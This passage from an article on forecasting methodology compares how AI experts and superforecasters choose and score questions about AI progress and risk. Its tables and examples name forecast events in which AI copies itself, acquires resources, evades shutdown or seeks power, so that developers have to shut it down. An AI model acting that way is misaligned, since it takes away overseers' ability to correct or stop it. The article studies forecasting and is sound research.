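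This kind of study, in which opponents work together under agreed rules, is called an adversarial collaboration. The participants debated on a private forum and held regular video calls. Each call paired a sceptic with a worried participant, and the two had to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes. Together, the participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into questions, for a total of 33, and participants spent roughly ten minutes forecasting each one. The organisers then developed the best ideas into four questions, and participants spent about an hour on each.

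The two groups barely changed their estimates of the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited the political response to AI after the release of GPT-4, which was unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the continued disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's best arguments well. Adversarial collaborations between scientists have been somewhat more successful. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% that they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers.

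The table shows some of the best and worst cruxes that resolve by 2030. The last two columns give the median value of information as a share of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, worried group | Chance, sceptics | Value, worried group | Value, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Two major powers declare war and fight for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
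| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Superforecasters become over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| The US requires testing of AI before release | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
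| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Each camp's best crux was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This is reasonable, because trusted colleagues who changed their minds would probably have seen something important. But the crux doesn't specify what they would have seen, and it is a poor guide for anyone who doesn't already trust one of the camps.

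The zeros for economic growth are more surprising, since people often treat growth as a sign of AI's power. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and the risk, or thought 4% was too ordinary to mean much because the US economy had grown that fast in the late 1990s. A higher threshold might have scored better. Wording also seems to have weakened a question about AI systems that pursue resources or self-preservation as a step towards other goals. Both camps thought such behavior was important, but the question required only four peer-reviewed examples, which one worried participant thought would be easy to produce.

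### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The question that came closest to interesting both camps, on AI copying itself, was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude that leading models could do all three things in the table outside the laboratory. A "yes" would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. A "no" would reassure some of the worried group, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities.

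The researchers expect the answer to shrink the gap for the median pair of one sceptic and one worried participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%. Even after a tenfold increase, a sceptic at 1% is still far below someone at 25%.

The other questions show the same pattern. Participants gave risk estimates for 37 events across the quick and longer questions. Whichever way an event turned out, the sceptics' median estimate stayed at or below 1.3% and the worried group's at or above 2%.

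The two people in the growth example disagree enormously, but one question would settle nearly everything between them because they agree about what the growth would mean. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore not quite right that no single question is likely to do much to close a large disagreement. It argues that if such a question existed, people would already disagree less. The real participants disagreed about what the events would mean, so the answers could not bring them to agree.

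Their disagreement is also mostly about what happens after 2030. Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100, AI would surpass humans at thinking in nearly all economically relevant fields. But they differed on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, a forecast that events before 2030 can do little to test.

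The measurements are rough. Participants twice answered the question about AI copying itself, once in ten minutes and once in an hour, with slightly different wording. Between the first and second answers, the worried group's median probability fell from 40% to 25%, and their median estimate of the risk if the answer was "no" rose from 12% to 23%. With only 11 people in each group, small differences in the ranking of cruxes don't mean much.

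A set of cruxes would also make a lopsided test of accuracy. The worried group gave the higher median probability on 30 of the 37 questions, the sceptics on four, and the groups tied on three. The break-even rate for the question about AI copying itself is 13%, so on a set of questions with similar forecasts, the worried group would score better if more than about one event in eight happened. People look for cruxes among dramatic events, and most dramatic events don't happen within seven years, which favors the sceptics.

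One of the four exceptions concerned AI solving new mathematical problems, which the sceptics gave a 20% chance and the worried group 10%. If AI's recent results meet the question's exact resolution criteria, the sceptics will have forecast a striking advance in AI more accurately than the worried group. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would hardly change.

### Conditional trees

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The interviewee then named an event that was at least 10% likely to happen by a date such as 2030 and would greatly change that estimate. Next, the interviewee supposed that the event had happened and named a further warning sign for a later date, and then usually a third. The researchers call the resulting chain of events and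 probabilities a conditional tree.

A separate team wrote 75 precise questions so that the interviewees didn't have to. Most of the experts were worried about AI. Of the 21, 13 put the risk of extinction above 10%, and only one put it below 1%.

Eight superforecasters then rated the 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. One of the eight lacked the official title but had a comparable record. All of them had taken part in the adversarial collaboration, so the two studies are not independent evidence about what superforecasters find informative. The researchers used these ratings, along with guesses about which questions the worried experts would value, to choose most of the questions for a longer survey. Superforecasters gave full ratings to 13 of the interview questions and to 10 popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

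Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than all ten popular questions. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative (*p* = 0.025). Among those resolving later, they were 11 times as informative, but that difference could more easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.10). By their own estimates, the superforecasters learned nothing from popular questions about AI-made films and language models playing chess.

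Questions written to be informative unsurprisingly beat questions chosen for their popularity, but the comparison also has a selection problem. The researchers picked most of the interview questions because they had done well in the first round, and didn't filter the popular questions this way. As a check, they included two interview questions drawn at random from those ranked in the bottom half, which averaged 0.14% of the maximum value, about the same as the popular questions' 0.12%. Two questions from the bottom half are not enough evidence that the interviews added nothing, but some of the ninefold advantage probably comes from choosing among 75 candidates. A fairer test would have filtered a similar number of platform questions in the same way.

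Individual respondents also had a large influence on the average scores. The best-scoring question for 2030 was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or other parts of normal life. Its average score among superforecasters was 3.55% of the maximum, mainly because one person gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their estimate of extinction a hundredfold if it happened. Without that person, the average would be about 0.5% of the maximum.

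The study did improve on the adversarial collaboration in one way, by asking how several answers together would change the forecasts. Seven superforecasters considered every combination of four warning signs: the shutting-out of people just described, cheap pathogens able to cause extinction, AI causing more than a million deaths without an effective response, and developers having to shut down an AI that was seeking power. On average, they put the risk at 0.94%. This would rise about 11-fold, to roughly 10%, if all four signs appeared, and fall by about two-thirds if none did. Seeing all four could therefore bring the sceptics much closer to the worried experts, whose average was 17%, though the sceptics thought this combination unlikely.

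### Did the camps value the same questions?

In the adversarial collaboration, the worried group and the sceptics mostly valued different questions. The worried group's best cruxes were largely about alignment, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technology and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. The two top-five lists overlapped only in that each group was interested in its own peers.

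*Conditional Trees* found a little more overlap. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 worried experts, each of whom rated only a few questions. Among the questions resolving by 2030, both groups ranked the one about AI shutting people out of normal life first. But they differed greatly on several others, as these average shares of the maximum value show.

| Question | Superforecasters | Worried experts |
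|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of normal life by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Experts judge that cheap pathogens able to cause extinction will be feasible (2030) | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| Machines match human intelligence by 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |
| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |

The last question shows how one answer can move the two groups' estimates in opposite directions, which could widen their disagreement. If no aligned general AI existed by 2070, the experts would on average raise their estimates of the risk of extinction by half, presumably because they would expect unaligned systems to exist instead. The superforecasters would lower theirs by about a fifth, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest this is because they would take the answer as a sign that nobody had built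 general AI of any kind.

Only four to six experts rated each question, so some of these differences may be noise. Because all the surveyed experts were worried and all the superforecasters were sceptical, the study can't show whether expertise or opinion explains the differences that are real.

The experts also found later questions much more informative. Those resolving between 2050 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030. The worried group in the adversarial collaboration gave its highest rating, 8.9%, to a question about explosive economic growth by 2070. The questions these people found most informative will be answered too late to guide decisions about AI in the next few years.

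### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the gold medal

In late 2021, the AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length online about how AI would develop. Christiano expected fast but fairly continuous progress, with past trends remaining a useful guide, while Yudkowsky thought abrupt jumps were more likely. They struggled to find a near-term event on which they would bet differently, even though their long-run expectations differed greatly.

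Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question they disagreed on, which was whether an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by the 2025 contest. Christiano gave this an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI reached that level in time, so Yudkowsky did better. If his forecast is treated as exactly 16%, his Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85.

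Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. An onlooker who had thought each man equally likely to understand AI better should therefore move to about 67% for Yudkowsky. If AI had fallen short, the onlooker should have moved only to about 52% for Christiano. Starting from even odds, the onlooker would need five independent results this favorable to become more than 95% confident in Yudkowsky.

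In the February 2022 post where he recorded the forecasts, Christiano wrote that a gold medal would give Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which is the same doubling of the odds. He also thought it might raise his own probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden rise in AI's power, from 30% to 50%. Since he gave the medal an 8% chance, the question was worth about 1.3% of the maximum to him, similar to the better cruxes from the institute's studies.

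The medal is weaker evidence about sudden jumps than about the speed of progress. Someone who expected smooth but very rapid improvement in mathematics could have given it a higher probability than either man did. Neither can claim to have predicted it, because both thought it unlikely, or at least Yudkowsky didn't commit to thinking it likely. The result also isn't direct evidence about whether powerful AI would be dangerous. But because the two had agreed on the question in advance, neither could easily complain that somebody had chosen it to make him look bad.

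The same medal was better evidence about the groups in the 2022 tournament, because their forecasts of 8.6% and 2.3% differed almost fourfold. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues had used this contest as an example of experts and superforecasters agreeing about the near future, because their median dates for a gold medal, 2030 and 2035, were only five years apart. Groups with similar median dates can still differ several-fold in the probability they give to something happening unusually soon. Some of the tournament questions that looked uninformative may therefore still divide the groups, if events move fast enough.

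## Ways to build a fairer question set

Questions on which experts and generalists disagree are the best for telling the two groups apart. But researchers who asked only those questions would learn little about which group forecasts AI better in general. They also need questions that weren't chosen to provoke disagreement, for example ones drawn at random from a large collection.

### Drawing at random from a bank

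Every night, ForecastBench's software collects questions from nine sources. Four are forecasting sites, where it prioritizes actively traded questions. The other five are databases, which supply numbers for question templates, such as whether protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. A language model then sorts the questions by topic and removes poor ones.

The software draws a new set from this bank every two weeks. *ForecastBench* describes the original design, in which the software took the same number of questions from each source and spread them as evenly as possible over the topics within that source. Superforecasters and members of the public answered 200 questions drawn from the larger set that AI systems received. All forecasts were due on the same day. Each database question had eight possible answer dates, from a week to ten years away.

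Drawing questions at random from a bank stops researchers from picking ones that suit one side. The error bars then show how much the result would vary across other draws from the same bank.

Changing how questions are drawn can't fix gaps in the question bank. Taking equal numbers from each source cuts ForecastBench's questions about armed conflict from half of the bank to roughly a ninth of the draw, which is a big improvement. But science and technology questions would rise only from 4% to perhaps 6%, because the databases contain almost none. AI doesn't have its own category.

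Drawing at random from only the AI questions on forecasting sites would produce a set about AI, but it would reflect what the sites' users thought worth writing and trading. If they write five questions about new models for every one about hospitals using AI, even a large random sample will have about the same ratio.

The original ForecastBench also partly addressed the problem of early scoring. Until a question from a forecasting site resolved, the organizers scored forecasts against the site's latest crowd forecast, so slow questions stayed in the results. In a comparison of experts and generalists, this would favor whichever group's forecasts were closer to the crowd's. If the crowd and the generalists both say 20% and the experts say 40%, the generalists get a provisional squared error of 0 and the experts get 0.04, even if the experts' forecast later proves more accurate.

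### Letting AI write the questions

Researchers could depend less on the users of forecasting sites if software wrote the questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system that does this. They work for FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. Their system works as follows:

1. The researchers supply 2,500 "seeds", which are texts to base questions on. They used 2,000 news articles and 500 revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index.
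2. An AI agent with web access reads each seed and proposes between one and seven rough questions.
3. Another agent gives each question precise resolution rules. This produced 14,073 questions.
4. Further agents rate each question's quality, its clarity, and whether an AI agent will be able to find the answer. Only questions with top marks on all three survive.
5. Software removes duplicates, which left 1,499 questions, about 11% of the total.

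The questions covered the last months of 2025. In January 2026, three AI agents looked up the answers, and a different model broke ties. A human forecaster then checked 100 questions, judged three of them unusable and found four mistakes in the system's resolutions. From this, the researchers estimate that about 96% of the questions were usable and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Metaculus, where people write the questions, has historically annulled about 8%. Outside forecasters rated a sample somewhat less favorably, accepting 75.2% of the questions and calling 16.8% trivial or uninteresting.

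The choice of topics isn't neutral, though. When Bosse and colleagues sorted the questions into 12 topics, regulation was the largest and AI wasn't one of them. They acknowledge that news articles favor current affairs over science and technology. They used seeds partly because language models tend to repeat themselves when asked to think up varied topics, so the person who chooses the seeds still decides what the questions are about.

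The seeds can also favor certain answers. When a big institution had announced a plan, questions about whether it would carry out the plan within three months almost always resolved "no". Over the whole set, 29% of questions resolved "yes", while the AI forecasters gave average probabilities between 37% and 42%. AI questions seeded with company announcements would probably favor people who expect delays, while those seeded from benchmark leaderboards might well favor people who expect fast progress.

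Requiring answers that are easy to look up could bias the question set further. The agents had trouble with databases that need a search form, pages that load only after a click, and long PDF files. Official figures on jobs and on how many firms use AI are often published in these formats, while benchmark scores are usually on a public web page. The filter may therefore remove more adoption and impact questions than benchmark questions, although nobody seems to have checked.

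FutureSearch describes a later set of questions as one for which expertise in any single domain is not enough. That design makes sense in a test of general forecasting ability, but it would put specialists at a disadvantage in a comparison with generalists.

Researchers can measure this sort of bias when questions are easy to generate. They could generate one set of AI questions from technical papers and another from the business press, and give both to the same forecasters. If the experts beat the generalists on one set and lost on the other, the results would show how much the source material mattered.

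### Quotas and who sets them

Organisers can also fix the number of questions of each type in advance. LEAP's five categories would be a reasonable basis for quotas, since they include adoption and impacts as well as capabilities. Quotas would keep benchmark questions from dominating a set just because they are easy to write.

Ideally, someone with no stake in who wins should choose the quotas. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal for forecasting in the US government, would have officials at bodies such as the National Security Council help turn their policy questions into precise forecasting questions. These officials have a good claim to decide what matters because they need the answers, and they aren't competing. ARLIS's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about using crowdsourced forecasting*, from a University of Maryland laboratory, takes the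 more common view that experts are needed to identify the questions. That is often true, but experts who then compete have helped choose the questions they are tested on.

A finance ministry and an AI company's safety team would choose different quotas because they want to compare forecasters' accuracy on different topics, and both choices could be right.

Quotas fix the share of each question type, but the selection within a type can still be biased. An organiser could fill a quota of ten benchmark questions with new tests, on which scores usually rise steeply, or with old tests on which progress has nearly stopped. The shares can also shift if some questions can't be scored. Suppose a study asks 20 benchmark questions and 20 impact questions, but can score only 18 of the benchmark questions and six of the impact questions. Benchmarks then make up 75% of the results instead of 50%. The researchers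 can restore the balance by averaging the results for each type and weighting the two averages equally, though the impact average will be based on only six questions.

### Regular tournaments on milestones

In April 2026, Sarma and colleagues proposed frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away. Nobody can have a track record of forecasting the arrival of artificial general intelligence, so they want forecasters to build track records on nearer events. The organisers would use standard question formats and track machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets separately. They would eventually give more weight to the long-range forecasts of the groups with better records.

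Repeating the contest would reduce the risk that one surprising year decides the result, but overlapping tournaments would reduce it less than the same number of non-overlapping ones. If a new tournament started every six months and had questions running for up to two years, four could be open at once, and an unexpected advance in training methods could affect all of them.

The proposal also leaves open what counts as a milestone, and this choice can affect which forecasters score better. Sarma and colleagues note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, yet a study of the Danish labour market found minimal economic effects up to early 2024. A question about users would have favored people who expected AI to spread fast, while a question about earnings or hours would have favored people who expected little to change. In another study they cite, experienced programmers believed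 that AI tools had made them 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower. Forecasters who expected a speed-up would have been right if the question relied on programmers' own reports, but wrong if it relied on measured times.

The plan to weight forecasters by their records could spread the bias. If most of the milestones were benchmark scores and AI researchers won, their views on employment in 2040 would gain weight too, even though the tournaments wouldn't have tested how well they forecast employment. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on short, precise questions and badly calibrated on long, vague ones. Keeping a separate record for each type of question would solve part of this problem.

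### Letting the two sides choose

In adversarial question choice, the sides that disagree pick the questions. Its main attraction is efficiency. Suppose one group gives the true probability *p* for every event and the other is off by *d*. The number of independent questions needed for the better group's expected lead to reach twice its standard error is

16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*².

If the forecasts are 10% and 30% and the true chance is 30%, this gives the earlier figure of 84 questions. If they are 10% and 50% and the true chance is 50%, 25 questions are enough, so using questions with large disagreements saves much time and money.

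Questions chosen because the groups disagree sharply don't show who is more accurate in general. If the groups agree on nearly everything else, the winner's lead will look far too big. The less accurate group can also come out ahead. Suppose that on 90 of 100 questions, the groups differ by 10 percentage points and the experts are right, which gives them an expected Brier score lead of 0.01 on each. On the other ten, the groups differ by 25 points because the experts are overconfident, and the generalists have an expected lead of 0.0625 on each. The experts are slightly better over all 100 questions, by about 0.003 on average, but a researcher who kept only the ten largest disagreements would conclude that the generalists were much better.

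Choosing the questions with the largest disagreements also has practical problems. Researchers must collect forecasts before they can choose, and some of the gaps they find will come from hasty answers. The disagreements may also run mostly in one direction, as they did in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, so one unusual year could settle most of them in the same group's favor.

Equal nominations, in which each side writes half of the questions without seeing the other side's forecasts, at least partly avoid both problems. One side may still win overall because it is better at finding questions that suit it, so researchers should report the two halves separately. Suppose the experts lead by 0.05 on their own questions and trail by 0.03 on the generalists' questions. Their combined lead of 0.01 is weak evidence that they forecast better, since each side did better on its own questions.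 If the experts also led on the generalists' questions, their lead would be hard to attribute to question selection.

Vetoes let each side strike out questions it thinks unfair. A side that trusts its own forecasts has no reason to veto a question merely because the other side disagrees. If the experts say 30% and the generalists say 10%, each side expects, by its own probability, to beat the other by 0.04 on the Brier score. A veto therefore suggests that a side has found a flaw in the wording or privately doubts its forecast. Organisers should publish the vetoed questions and the reasons. They should also limit the number of vetoes and replace each vetoed question with another on the same subject, so that a side can't remove a whole subject on which it expects to do badly.

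Software may help find the disagreements without months of meetings. *Why They Disagree* (2025) describes software that extracts the main arguments of AI optimists and pessimists from episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast and identifies the question each debate depends on. It covers jobs and personal relationships as well as existential risk, so it could suggest subjects that people focused on benchmarks would overlook. Someone would still have to turn those subjects into questions with dates and resolution rules, and podcast guests are not a random sample of either side.

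### Tests built from one model's failures

By around 2020, language models were doing so well on standard tests that researchers began to build harder ones from questions that a particular model got wrong, which meant the questions targeted one contestant. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), paid workers wrote questions to fool a model, and another person had to be able to answer them correctly.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined how filtering a test against one model affects comparisons between 18 models. The researchers took ordinary tests and used one model at a time as the "adversary". They built simple classifiers on that model's internal representations and removed the questions that these classifiers usually got right. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none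 scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

Using a model as the adversary, to filter the test, hurt that model's ranking most. Nearly every model fell several places when the researchers used it this way, and none rose. The weakest models had no room to fall. The order of the other models also changed a lot depending on which adversary the researchers used.

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, explain why a test made of questions that one model got wrong can mislead. A new model can come top by making fewer mistakes than that model or just by making different ones. Suppose two models each get ten different questions wrong out of the same 100. On a test made of the first model's mistakes, the first scores zero and the second scores 100%, though they were equally accurate on the full 100.

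A question set could also be adversarial to superforecasters, for example if a researcher filled a new contest with benchmark questions because superforecasters had done badly on such questions in the 2022 tournament. The contest might still be worth running to see if they had learned from their mistakes, but it would be an unfair test of who forecasts AI better.

The comparison isn't exact, because a test designer can see which questions a model gets wrong, while someone who nominates a forecasting question can only guess where the other side is weak. The unfairness should therefore be milder, unless researchers choose the questions after learning the answers. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents* shows one way to handle that case. To get hard questions, it selected 200 on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored badly or given inconsistent answers, then measured their difficulty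 with a different model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Scoring Gemini on those questions would have made it look worse than it was, partly because some of its failures were bad luck.

Equal nominations address part of the objection, because each side then faces questions aimed at its own weaknesses. Phang and colleagues suggest a similar approach for language tests, filtering with several different models instead of one. Bowman and Dahl would go further and compare how hard it is to find valid questions that each system gets wrong, while also keeping an ordinary test. For forecasters, the ordinary test would be a random draw from a question bank. Without it, the set would still lack the questions that neither side thought worth nominating.

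Phang and colleagues also found that the filtered tests contained more questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the right answer, a problem that using several adversaries would not solve. Large disagreements between forecasters may likewise arise because the rule for resolving a question is ambiguous, as some did on LEAP's question about the Millennium Problems. Before using a question because it divides the groups, organisers should ask a few people from each group to say in their own words what would count as "yes".

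### Reweighting the results

A study with an unbalanced set is still useful if researchers report the results by type. Suppose experts lead by 0.10 on benchmark questions and trail by 0.03 on everything else. If benchmarks carry a share *w* of the weight, the overall gap is

*D* = 0.10*w* − 0.03(1 − *w*) = 0.13*w* − 0.03.

This is zero when *w* is 0.03/0.13, or about 23%.

| Weight on benchmarks | Overall *D* | Winner |
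|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.030 | Generalists |
| 10% | −0.017 | Generalists |
| 23% | 0.000 | Tie |
| 50% | +0.035 | Experts |
| 75% | +0.068 | Experts |
| 100% | +0.100 | Experts |

If the researchers had asked 30 benchmark questions and ten others, they would probably have announced that experts lead by 0.068. Publishing the results for every weight on benchmark questions, from 0% to 100%, with the margin of error, would be better. A finance ministry that cares mostly about jobs and adoption could then use the result near 10%, while a laboratory's safety team might use the one near 80%. Publishing the full range also stops the researchers from choosing a weight after seeing which one gives the more exciting result.

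The crossing point depends heavily on how far the experts really trail on the other questions. If the gap is 0.06, benchmarks need to carry 37.5% of the weight for the experts to draw level, but if it is 0.01, 9% is enough.

ForecastBench already reweights its results so that its two types of question count equally overall. For the superforecasters, each question from a forecasting site counts about nine times as much as a database question, judging by the numbers of resolved questions that Dominus reports. This seems sensible if the database questions are numerous only because software can produce them easily, but somebody who cared more about economic statistics could reasonably choose different weights.

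Reweighting makes a result less precise. Suppose a study has 36 benchmark questions and four others, all equally noisy and independent, and the researchers give each type half the weight. The result is then only as precise as an average over about 14 questions, because half of it depends on four. Reweighting also cannot help with a subject that has no questions.

### A protocol

These methods fix different problems, so a study would do well to combine them. The numbers below are only one possibility.

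1. **State the target population.** For example, a finance ministry might want to know who better predicts AI's capabilities, adoption, effects on jobs and effects on security over the next two years. The organisers publish this before anyone writes a question, along with the weight the ministry gives to each subject.
2. **Fill quotas from three sources.** Each of the four subjects gets 30 questions. The organisers draw ten at random from a bank, which can include automatically written questions. Experts nominate ten and generalists nominate ten. The nominators don't take part as forecasters. Each side may veto two questions per subject, with reasons, and the same source supplies the replacements.
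3. **Choose thresholds by rule.** For any quantity that changes over time, the organisers ask about the present value, the value that the recent trend would reach and a value well above it. This gives nobody a chance to pick the one threshold that suits their side.
4. **Use common deadlines.** All forecasts are due on the same day. Questions resolve at 12 or 24 months, and the organisers score each batch only after its deadline, even if some answers came early.
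5. **Register the plan.** Before collecting any forecasts, the organisers publish the questions, the resolution rules, the scoring method and a list of which questions belong together in a cluster.
6. **Assign questions at random.** Each forecaster answers 30 of the 120. With 40 people in each group, every question gets ten forecasts from each side, and nobody can stick to the subjects they know best.
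7. **Analyse by cluster.** The researchers calculate the gap on each question, average the gaps within clusters and then within subjects, and resample whole clusters for the error bars. They report each subject and each source of questions separately, then the curve of weights. They also list every question that they could not score.

Questions about three thresholds on the same benchmark belong in one cluster, so the effective number of questions will be well below 120. Organisers who want to detect a small difference would have to ask about more subjects or repeat the study in later years. Checking the answers takes relatively little time. In Bosse and colleagues' study, a human with AI assistance took 13 minutes to resolve each question carefully. At that rate, 120 questions would take about 26 hours.

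Existing studies have tried many of these methods separately. ForecastBench draws questions at random, uses a common due date and bases its error bars on the gap on each question. It assigned each superforecaster 20 random questions, though they could add others. LEAP gives both groups the same questions, covering capabilities and adoption. The AI Digest survey had a common deadline and mostly asked for numbers instead of setting thresholds. In the adversarial collaboration, both camps suggested questions, though the organisers made the final choice.

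No published comparison of AI experts and generalists seems to have stated a weighted target population of questions in advance, or to have had each group nominate half of the questions and then scored the halves separately. Neither step would take many resources, and organisers could add both to an existing panel such as LEAP, which already has the forecasters.
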